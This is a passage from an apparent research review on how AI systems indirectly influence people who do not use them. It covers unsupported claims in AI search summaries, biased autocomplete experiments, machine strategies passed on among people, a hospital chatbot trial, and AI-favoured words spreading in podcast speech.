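AI summaries can contain claims that their own sources don't support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery broke 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The model found no support for 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. According to one summary, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft only loops around it.

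The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The team didn't check social media posts and videos, and if those supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed before the team could save the pages. Health summaries had support for 94.8% of their claims, which was above average.

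A claim can match its source and still be false, so accuracy has to be tested separately. The AI startup Oumi checked Google's summaries against SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of 4,326 answers were correct when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% when it used Gemini 3. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA's questions differ from what people normally search for, so the error rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

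Oumi also found that the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers from Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 11% from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, who counted single claims rather than whole answers. A typical summary in their audit contained about a dozen claims, and 58% of summaries had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure for Gemini 3. Hardly any readers open the sources, where they could catch some of these errors.

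### AI summaries of AI-written pages

Some of the pages that AI summaries cite are also written by AI. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues of searches on topics such as health and money. Google's summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the auditors accounted for each page's search ranking.

The share of cited pages that are AI-generated depends on the search tool and the AI detector. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, classed about 16% of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as AI-generated, and nearly 28% of those cited by Copilot. Ong (2025), in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, reports that a detector built by the marketing software company Ahrefs labelled 3.6% of pages cited in Google's summaries as purely AI, 8.6% as purely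 human and 87.8% as a mixture. Because the mixed category is so large, these results give little indication of how much AI contributed.

AI summaries' citing of AI-written pages matters most when those pages contain errors. If a small newspaper publishes an AI-invented statistic about a school levy and Google's summary repeats it, a reader may see it in both places and take the second as confirmation of the first.

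### Lasting effects and non-users

Nobody knows how long a summary's effect on opinions lasts. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, the typical participant finished the whole session, including the questions, in under five minutes. The effect of one summary may fade within days, or the opinions of someone who sees several a week on the same subject may keep shifting in the same direction. Agarwal and Sen followed people for two weeks, which is long enough to start testing this, but they asked about satisfaction with Google and attitudes to AI, not opinions on the subjects people had searched for.

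Xu, Dash and colleagues didn't test whether summaries affect chatbot users and non-users differently, and their experiment was too small to measure any difference precisely. A benefits summary changed attitudes by an estimated 0.38 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18. If half the participants had been non-users, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would have been about 0.36, nearly as large as the overall effect. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall effect would take about four times as many people, or roughly 8,000.

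## Conversation with people who use AI

A bookkeeper who does not use AI hears an argument about a school levy over lunch from a daughter-in-law who asked ChatGPT about the levy the week before. AI can influence a non-user this way only if the chatbot changes the user's views or wording and the user then changes the non-user's.

There is good evidence that AI influences the people who use it. It is much harder to test whether they pass that influence on to the people they talk to, because researchers have to measure the effect on those people too, and most experiments on AI influence study only the user.

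Influence probably shrinks as it passes from one person to the next. Suppose ChatGPT moves the daughter-in-law half a point against the levy on a five-point scale, a shift taken from an experiment on other topics. Suppose also that everyone she talks to moves a tenth as far as she did, a fraction invented for this example because nobody has measured it. The bookkeeper then moves by 0.05 points, too little to notice. But if the daughter-in-law discusses the levy with twenty people, their shifts add up to a full point, twice her own.

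### How writing with AI changes the writer

The half point comes from "Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues", which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in Science Advances in March 2026. The paper's two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some wrote alone, and others used a GPT-3.5 autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour testing. As they typed, the tool suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could insert by pressing tab. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

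People who had the autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the people who never accepted a suggestion, about 30%, shifted. The fixed list had a weaker effect. Reading such a list is similar to reading an AI search summary, as non-users do, so writing with AI may well influence people more than reading its output does.

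The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how far each person's views shifted. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool, now running on GPT-4, offered to finish the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. Participants who used the tool again shifted towards the AI's position, while the views of those who wrote alone did not change.

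About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the tool had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped": neither the participants warned about the bias beforehand nor those told about it straight afterwards shifted their views any less.

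This lack of awareness probably helps AI's influence spread further, because a user who believes she formed her view herself will present it as her own.

As in the experiment with one-sided search summaries, the researchers built in the bias and measured opinions right after the task. Ordinary AI use may therefore have less effect, and if a shift in opinion fades within hours, it is unlikely to influence anyone else.

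It's also unclear why people's opinions shifted. They may have adjusted them to fit what they had just written, or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily. If the second explanation is right, users would also have those arguments ready when the subject comes up in conversation.

A user can pass on AI's influence in writing even if her own opinion soon reverts. Waldron (2023) describes an earlier experiment of this kind in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write one that agreed with it. Anyone who later read such a paragraph would see the AI's position attributed to a person.

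### What AI users say to other people

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, looked for ChatGPT's words in the speech of people who had just used it. They asked 97 people, mostly students, to answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. They randomly gave each participant a version instructed to sound either warm or formal. For example, the warm version often wrote "sorry" and the formal one often wrote "regarding". Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used or what it had written.

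People who have just dealt with complaints will use words like "customer" and "response" regardless of what the AI wrote. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words each utterance shared with the participant's own ChatGPT session, and how many it shared with the session of a random participant from the other group. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79. The difference is small, about one extra word in every five utterances, but unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.02). The paper's estimate of roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance looks too high given these averages.

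So users carried some of the AI's style into a conversation with someone who had not seen it. The researchers analysed only the participants' speech, though, and didn't check whether the interviewers picked up any of the words. The experiment therefore shows AI wording reaching a listener, but not what the listener did with it. (Whether AI-favoured words are spreading through everyday speech is a separate question, which needs recordings from before and after ChatGPT.)

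In their other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people, 69 in all, spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over a video call. An "AI assistant", which was really a set of recordings, interrupted them at fixed times with hints. Some recordings used an actor's voice and others a robotic one, and the hints were useful for half of the teams and useless for the rest. After the assistant used a particular name for something in the puzzle, teams became 6 percentage points more likely to use it too, and 15 points more likely if the voice sounded human and the hints were useful. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, although 77% of participants didn't regard it as a member of the team.

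Every member of every team had heard the assistant, so a player who began to use its word could have picked it up from the assistant or from a teammate. Playing the hints to only one member of each team would have distinguished these two sources. Riedl and colleagues call the results of both experiments "spillover", but neither experiment measured a *spillover effect* in the statistical sense, which is a change in one person's outcome that other people's AI use causes while the person's own use stays the same.

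In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants use a chatbot to prepare for a discussion of a social issue. The chatbot always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave both sides. Participants then discussed the issue with another person by text. Those who had prepared with the disagreeing chatbot changed their opinions more, while those who had prepared with the agreeing one used more agreeable language towards their human partner.

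Both findings concern the person who had used the chatbot, but they suggest that non-users can also influence users in conversation. If a chatbot has made a user more willing to change her mind, she may adopt the non-user's opinion before she passes on anything from the AI.

This design could test both links if researchers measured the partner's opinion before and after the discussion, but it would need far more people. Suppose AI moves users by half a point and opinions have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If partners move half as far as users, researchers would need about 370 pairs with AI and 370 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If partners move a tenth as far, they would need about 9,200 pairs of each kind. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) lists the spread of AI-derived beliefs through social networks as a question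 for future research.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

The clearest evidence that people can pass on what they learn from a machine comes from *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 1,155 people played a game in which they moved through networks of 12 nodes connected by 30 links. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points, and players had ten moves to collect as many points as they could. They saw only the links that led out of nodes they had already reached.

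Most people avoid losses, which is a mistake in this game. A player who always takes the best link available can earn at most 2,000 points, by collecting 200 ten times. Accepting three losses of 50 first lets a player reach the links worth 400 and collect seven of them, for a total of 2,650. A simple learning program (not a chatbot) found this strategy in about five minutes of training.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight players in the starting generation were machines. The other 15 had only people. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and tried each network themselves. Then they played four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from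 how they played. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

Only the starting generation contained machines. People in the next generation could watch a machine play, but everyone after that could learn only from other people. Players in the last generation were four steps removed from the machines.

| | With machines at the start | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 15 | 15 |
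| Human participants | 555 | 600 |
| Strategy present in every later generation | 9 | 0 |
| Strategy present in some generations | 6 | 1 |
| Strategy never present | 0 | 14 |

Of the 600 people in populations without machines, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The strategy survived to the end in nine of the 15 populations that had included machines. People there also seem to have understood it. In each generation, between 30% and 50% of players wrote, in notes nobody else would read, that accepting losses early on is worthwhile.

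The strategy survived in the sense that at least the best player in each generation still used it, but there are signs that it was fading. Populations that had started with machines outscored the others by about 405 points in the first generation of learners and by 229 in the last. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the advantage shrank by over 40% in three handovers between generations.

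Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts among people if it meets three conditions:

- People rarely find it on their own. Otherwise the machine adds nothing.
- People can learn it and show it to others. In pilot versions of the game, strategies that needed long and exact sequences of moves didn't get passed on.
- People can see that it works better, so that they choose to copy those who use it.

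In a computer simulation, machines made it possible for a hard-to-find strategy to last when players copied the best scorer they could see. The machines' advantage was gone by the last generation if players copied someone at random instead. In the real experiment, players could see the scores, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine.

An opinion about a school levy has no score that would show the bookkeeper whether people who oppose the levy do better than people who support it, so she has to go by how much she trusts the speaker and how well the argument fits what she already believes. Players were also new to the game and earned money for doing well. Part of their bonus depended on how well their learners did, and few people talking at lunch have such a stake in being copied accurately.

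The finding therefore applies best to practical knowledge whose effects other people can see. If ChatGPT teaches the daughter-in-law a better way to prune roses, the neighbours can see the roses and ask her how she did it. For political opinions, the experiment shows that a chain of people can preserve something that came from a machine, but not how often they do.

### Patients, doctors and other patients

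Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of transmission in a hospital field experiment, *Directional AI Advice*, and didn't find it. They worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, for a month in the summer of 2025 and randomly chose 117 of its 179 physicians. A random half of the patients who booked online with these physicians received a link to a medical chatbot before their visit. The patients of the other 62 physicians received no link.

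The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with the link to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription than other patients of the same physicians, and 2.7 points more likely to get a test. Only 17% of patients with the link used it. If the link affected only those who used it, the chatbot lowered their chance of a prescription by about 27 points.

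This experiment is good evidence that AI can influence people who talk to its users. The physicians had not seen the chatbot's advice and didn't know about the experiment, yet they made different decisions after talking to patients who had used it. The effects were larger among physicians who said they valued what patients learn elsewhere. But the physicians may not have changed their medical opinions, since a doctor may leave out an antibiotic because the patient doesn't want one and still think it was a good idea.

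If the doctors had changed their minds, they should also have treated other patients differently. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared two groups of patients who had no access to the chatbot: those whose doctors were also seeing patients with access, and those whose doctors were not. They found no difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits. After the experiment ended, the two groups of doctors again treated their patients similarly.

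The influence may have lasted longer in the patients themselves. Three to six months later, patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a test when they visited the hospital, although this result was only marginally significant.

### Why the game and the hospital differ

One likely reason is that the physicians met very few chatbot users. Patients used the chatbot before 998 visits, or between eight and nine visits per physician over the month. By contrast, nine out of ten first learners in the game studied a machine's moves closely, four times in a row. Chen and colleagues say that their finding applies to the level of exposure in their experiment. A doctor whose patients nearly all consult a chatbot might behave differently, so the share of a person's contacts who use AI is worth measuring.

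The experiment could also easily have missed a small effect, such as doctors becoming one percentage point less likely to prescribe to people without access. Each of the two groups without access made about 6,000 visits, and nearly 90% of them ended with a prescription. A simple comparison between these groups has a margin of error of at least 1.2 percentage points, and accounting for differences between physicians would make it larger.

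Even with more chatbot users, the advice would have met only one of the conditions Brinkmann and colleagues propose, which is being easy to understand and pass on. Physicians already know that antibiotics have side effects, so they could have come up with the advice on their own. They had little chance to see whether it worked, because patients at this hospital rarely see the same specialist repeatedly. Unlike the players in the game, they also had years of habits to overcome.

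The bookkeeper resembles the physicians in some ways and the players in others. Like the physicians, she never learns whether the advice was right. But she may have no settled view of the levy, unlike a physician deciding about drugs, and may be hearing the argument for the first time. Conversation probably spreads AI's influence most easily when the subject is new to people and they have no settled view of it, especially if they hear the same argument from several people who all asked a chatbot. This is a guess from two experiments that differ in many ways, and neither measured opinions on public issues.

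### Messages that AI drafted

Much conversation now takes place in writing, where AI can supply the words. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested whether recipients suspect this. They asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter, or feedback on a project. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers varied what they told participants about them.

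| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI may have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores are in standard deviations, with 0 as the average rating. People who learned that AI had written the email thought much worse of Alex. But people who learned nothing about how it was written, as in everyday life, rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word.

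Even a reminder that AI might be involved made only a modest difference. The score of 0.13 is about a fifth of the way from 0.39 down to −0.94, which suggests that people put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%. Although 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, they guessed that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done so. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who take online surveys for money probably use AI more than their friends do.

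Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologizing for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. People who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than anyone else. People who don't use AI have less experience of how chatbots write, so they are unlikely to do better.

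These experiments used imaginary situations and measured what people thought of the sender, not whether the message persuaded them. Every participant read text by ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether an AI draft makes a better impression than the email Alex would have written alone.

Earlier studies summarized by Zhu and Molnar found that ready-made "smart replies" made people's language more positive, but that people judged a partner more harshly if they thought the partner was using smart replies. The studies also found that people were less willing to forgive someone when they knew AI had helped write the apology, though this effect was much smaller if AI had only translated the text or corrected the grammar. Recipients usually don't know that AI was used, so they mostly get the friendlier wording without becoming suspicious.

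### How small edits could add up

An AI edit can also change the opinion that a message expresses. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI button for improving posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models make similar edits to posts and arguments that people had written about 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

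The models still shifted the texts, mostly in the same directions as one another. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism, abortion and climate change more favourable on average, and posts about atheism less favourable. These edited versions stayed on the writer's side of the question, so a user might well have accepted them without noticing the shift.

To see what such edits could do to a whole community, Tsirtsis and colleagues added AI to a standard model of how opinions spread. In each round, everyone's opinion becomes a mixture of the one they started with and the ones they hear:

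new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion heard

The number *λ* is a person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, AI edits every message, and each edit pulls the message towards a fixed position *ν*:

opinion heard = *m* × real opinion + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

The closer *m* is to 1, the lighter the edit. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, the AI pulls messages towards 0.70, and *m* is 0.9. A single edit moves a message from 0.50 to 0.52. If people are easily swayed (*λ* = 0.2), opinions rise each round and settle at about 0.557, a shift nearly three times as large as that from one edit. If people give their starting opinion half the weight (*λ* = 0.5), opinions settle at about 0.518, so the network doesn't amplify the edit.

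In this model, a person's opinion depends on the messages she hears, whether or not AI edits the ones she sends. One non-user in a large community of users would therefore shift about as far as everybody else. Earlier experiments with people support the basic averaging rule, but Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the version with AI only through calculations and simulations. How far the non-user would move in practice depends on how much weight she gives to what others tell her, and on whether enough of them let AI edit their words.

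## AI-favoured words in everyday speech

Changes in writing don't show whether people's own language has changed, because a person who lets AI edit her messages can send words she would never say aloud. Pew Research Center found that words typical of AI more than doubled on English-language web pages between early 2023 and late 2025. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found the same trend in news stories in most of the languages it covers. AI may have written all of the extra words in both cases.

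In unscripted conversation, people choose their own words within a fraction of a second. If they say "delve" more often in casual talk, the word has probably entered their own vocabulary. Researchers have therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses.

### How researchers traced ChatGPT's words

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, carried out the largest of these searches, and expanded it in July 2026. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they took human-written scientific abstracts and asked three OpenAI models to polish, improve or clarify them. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing:

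score = ln(odds after editing) − ln(odds before editing)

The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of abstracts that contain the word. If a word appears in 1% of the original abstracts and 10% of the edited ones, its odds rise elevenfold, which gives a score of 2.4. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so editing multiplied its odds by more than 50.

The researchers then collected 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. Some podcasters read from scripts, which AI may have written, so the researchers kept only the 931,450 episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. Three assistants listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to remove episodes it classified as scripted, which left 824,634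 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on episodes it hadn't seen, so some scripted speech must remain.

### "Delve" with and without ChatGPT

Words go in and out of fashion for many reasons, so a rise after 2022 wouldn't be enough to show that ChatGPT was the cause. The researchers therefore estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had closely followed that of "delve" during the six years before the release. In science and technology podcasts, the mix was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and the rest six other words.

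The baseline deliberately excludes words similar in meaning to "delve". If people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes less common, and including it in the baseline would make the rise of "delve" look too large. The team also left out words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely.

If the mix predicts that 100 episodes in a month will contain "delve" and 144 do, the word is 44% above its baseline. This was the average gap in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

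| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology, weaker in education and business, and too small to distinguish from chance in the general sample. The later fall below the baseline is clear only in the general sample. In science and technology, the early rise in "delve" has certainly disappeared, but its 15% shortfall against the baseline could be due to chance.

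To check the method, Yakura and colleagues ran it on 100 other words, and none moved as far from its baseline as "delve" did. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 rose relative to their baselines, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly fell. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, the rise disappeared. Something around the end of 2022 made podcasters say AI-favoured words more often, and ChatGPT seems the most likely cause.

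The exact size of the effect is less certain. The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't change how often people say "arc", "dose" and the other words in the mix. If it made those words more common too, the true effect on "delve" is larger than 44%, and if it made them rarer, smaller. Yakura and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The same kind of interference distorts comparisons between chatbot users and non-users, though here the untreated group consists of words.

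One advantage of comparing words is that the estimate includes the speech of both users and non-users. The 44% is therefore an overall effect for one word among one set of speakers, combining what people picked up from their own chatbot use with what they picked up from everyone else.

### A smaller study of podcasts

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), from Florida State University, makes a simpler comparison. It covers 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after it, totalling 22.1 million words. Of 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 14 became more common and six less common. The combined frequency of the 20 words rose by about 23%, while that of a set of synonyms barely changed.

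"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study. But speakers used it only about 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 times in the later ones, so the increase could be due to chance. "Crucial" rose relative to its baseline in the larger study but fell by a quarter in this one.

Anderson and colleagues had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and they leave open whether AI caused the rise. Many of the words were already becoming more popular before 2022. "Align" may have risen simply because people on technology podcasts talk more about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's show also supplied nearly a third of the words from the later period, so a change in its guests could have affected the totals. The study supports the larger one but adds little evidence about the cause.

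### How people pick up a chatbot's words

Podcasts can't show how a word gets from a chatbot into someone's speech. Yakura and colleagues tested one route in an experiment with 496 people, who each played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, the participant had to identify the chatbot's picture from a set of six and then describe it aloud. The researchers told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup" and "repair" or "fix", and randomly chose which set of words each participant would see.

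Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present, for an imaginary future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. Fifteen people, or 3%, had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

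Random assignment makes this strong evidence that talking to a chatbot changes which words people say, at least for a few minutes, but nobody tested the participants again the next day. Swapping "cup" for "mug" is also easier than starting to say "delve", since people already use both words for the same object.

People don't seem to copy chatbots more than they copy each other. Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to those in studies of conversations between people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted their style to the model about as much as people adapt to a human partner. This makes it more plausible that AI's words reach non-users, who should pick them up from users in the same way.

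### Whether the words reach non-users

Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who don't use AI start writing more like it. According to Fortune (2025), the linguist Emily Bender has made a similar point, reasoning that AI text is hard to avoid online and in emails. Both may well be right, but the studies so far don't test whether AI changes the language of people who don't use it.

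The podcast data don't identify which speakers use AI, so they can't show whether non-users' speech has changed. Suppose 60% of the speakers on science and technology podcasts use chatbots, and that users and non-users said "delve" equally often before. The overall rise would be 44% whether users now said it 73% more often and non-users hadn't changed, or everyone said it 44% more often. The experiment doesn't help to choose between these explanations either, since every participant talked to a chatbot and 96% had used one before.

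Yakura and colleagues used only a computer simulation to study how AI-favoured words spread to people without direct contact with AI. The simulation had 2,000 speakers, each with about six neighbours, and two competing words. At the start, 10% of speakers preferred the first word. Speakers then repeatedly updated their preference by copying a randomly chosen neighbour. In one update out of 200, a speaker instead picked a word at random, with a 10% chance of picking the first.

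The researchers then added a central source, representing a chatbot, that always used the first word and was directly linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The word became more common throughout the network, even among speakers with no direct link to the source. A single speaker who always used the word but was linked to only six others had much less effect.

The simulation shows how a chatbot could change the language of people who never use it, but the outcome depends on the simulation's assumptions. A rough calculation that ignores the shape of the network suggests that the first word would settle at about 20% of speakers if the source reached 0.5% of them, and about 75% if it reached 10%. The word spreads so far because the simulated speakers copy almost anyone and rarely return to their old habits. Real people may give more weight to friends than to strangers, or refuse to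 say a word they dislike.

Researchers would need different recordings to separate users from non-users. Anderson and colleagues say they would have to follow the same speakers over several years and measure how much the speakers use AI and how much AI text they come across. If non-users with many AI-using friends began to say "meticulous" more often, while non-users with few such friends didn't, that would suggest the word spreads through conversation. The recordings would have to start before ChatGPT's release, because people with many AI-using friends may have spoken differently all along.

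An experiment would be quicker. After playing with the chatbot, each participant could play the guessing game with a second person who had never seen the chatbot's words, and who would then describe new pictures alone. In the existing experiment, people used the chatbot's word 35 percentage points more often than the alternative. If people copy each other as strongly as they copied the chatbot, the gap would be about 12 points (35% of 35) for the second person and about 4 points for a third. The margin of error with 496 people was about 2.5 points, so 500 pairs should be enough to detect the effect on the second person. Earlier experiments on conversation measured AI's words in what users said, but not in what their listeners said afterwards.

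### Whether writing is becoming more uniform

The best-known claim about non-users' writing comes from Dehghani's group at the University of Southern California. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much texts differ in complexity, including their sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They analysed 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers.

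The Reddit stories, the abstracts and the Patch articles each became less varied after ChatGPT's release. Increases in AI-written text helped predict later falls in variety among the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not among the Patch articles. Sourati and colleagues suggest that local reporters may have absorbed AI's style from what they read, even without using AI themselves.

If so, this would be a case of AI influencing non-users, but there are simpler explanations. The Patch articles stop in November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release, so the test could easily have missed a link with AI use. The team's AI detector was designed to detect text written entirely by AI, and may have missed articles that reporters wrote and AI edited. When the team had three models rewrite older texts, the texts usually became more alike, so AI editing alone could have had the same effect on the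 articles.

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied all 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers, and found that the vocabulary within each paper has recently become more varied. Sourati and colleagues also saw average complexity rise while the differences between texts shrank, so texts can have richer vocabularies and still resemble each other more.

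Kosch and colleagues also measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper, which is a more direct test of whether authors write alike. The share rose slightly in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, stayed higher until 2025, and returned to its old level in 2026. This gives little reason to think that AI has made the papers more uniform.

### Why "delve" became less common again

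In podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found a similar pattern in research abstracts, where "delve" and "intricate" began to decline after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly named them as signs of AI. Some other words that ChatGPT favours kept becoming more common. In the CHI papers, Kosch and colleagues counted 0.07 uses of "delve" per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026, while use of "underscore" kept rising.

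One explanation is that people avoid words that could make them sound like a chatbot. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI at the Poynter Institute, told Axios that he now avoids em dashes and worries that readers will think AI wrote his work.

The other explanation is that the chatbots changed. When GPT-3.5 edited research abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, multiplied them by about 40. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made the word slightly rarer than in the human originals.

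New models could explain most of the fall of "delve" in writing, because the AI text that authors paste in now contains the word less often. They explain less of the fall in speech. If people were only coming across the word less often, their use of it should return to its baseline. In the general sample of podcasts, it fell about 35% below the baseline, although it had never clearly risen there. That suggests some people dropped a word they had used long before ChatGPT. But the evidence isn't firm. The true shortfall could be as small as 7%, and the baseline is estimated from a mix of words chosen to match "delve" before 2022, which may be a poor guide to 2026.

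People also seem to avoid only the best-known signs of AI. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to sound more like their own writing. They removed 23% of the em dashes but seldom changed words typical of AI. In podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their baselines, perhaps because fewer people associate them with ChatGPT.

Non-users can avoid AI-favoured words too. If the bookkeeper keeps getting emails full of "delve", and her daughter-in-law tells her that ChatGPT writes this way, she may stop using the word in her own letters. AI has then changed her language by leading her to avoid its style. If half of all non-users reacted like this and said "delve" 20% less often, while the other half picked it up and said it 20% more often, average use wouldn't change.

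Avoidance can also mislead a researcher who compares users with non-users. If ChatGPT makes users say "delve" 10% more often and non-users 10% less often, the gap between them is 20 points, twice the effect on users.

### Why words say little about opinions

The words in these studies, such as "delve", don't express a position. This is partly why they are useful to researchers, since changes in opinion are unlikely to explain why people use them more. It also means that a rise in their use isn't a sign that opinions have changed.

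People probably also take up words more easily than opinions. Hardly anyone in the guessing game noticed the chatbot's wording, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" took no extra effort. An argument against the levy may conflict with what the listener already believes, and she may disagree with it, ask for evidence or forget it. Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" through repeated exposure, as words may do, but their data cover only words.

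Opinions can also spread without AI-favoured words. In the autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people who accepted none of the AI's phrases still moved towards its position. If a user put ChatGPT's argument entirely in her own words, a study of vocabulary would not detect its influence, even if she persuaded everyone who heard it.

Researchers could test in one experiment whether a chatbot's words and opinions spread to people who haven't used it. The chatbot would discuss a new local issue with each participant, using a few unusual but neutral words and arguing for one side, with the words and the side both chosen at random. Each participant would then discuss the issue with someone who hadn't used the chatbot. If this second person picked up the words but didn't change her mind, a study that counts AI-favoured words in podcasts could greatly overstate AI's influence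 on what non-users think. If she changed her mind without picking up the words, such a study could miss that influence altogether.

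## Why models of individual exposure fail

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't shows AI's effect on a whole population only if one person's AI use doesn't affect anyone else. Otherwise the error can be several times larger than the estimate, in either direction.

### Potential outcomes

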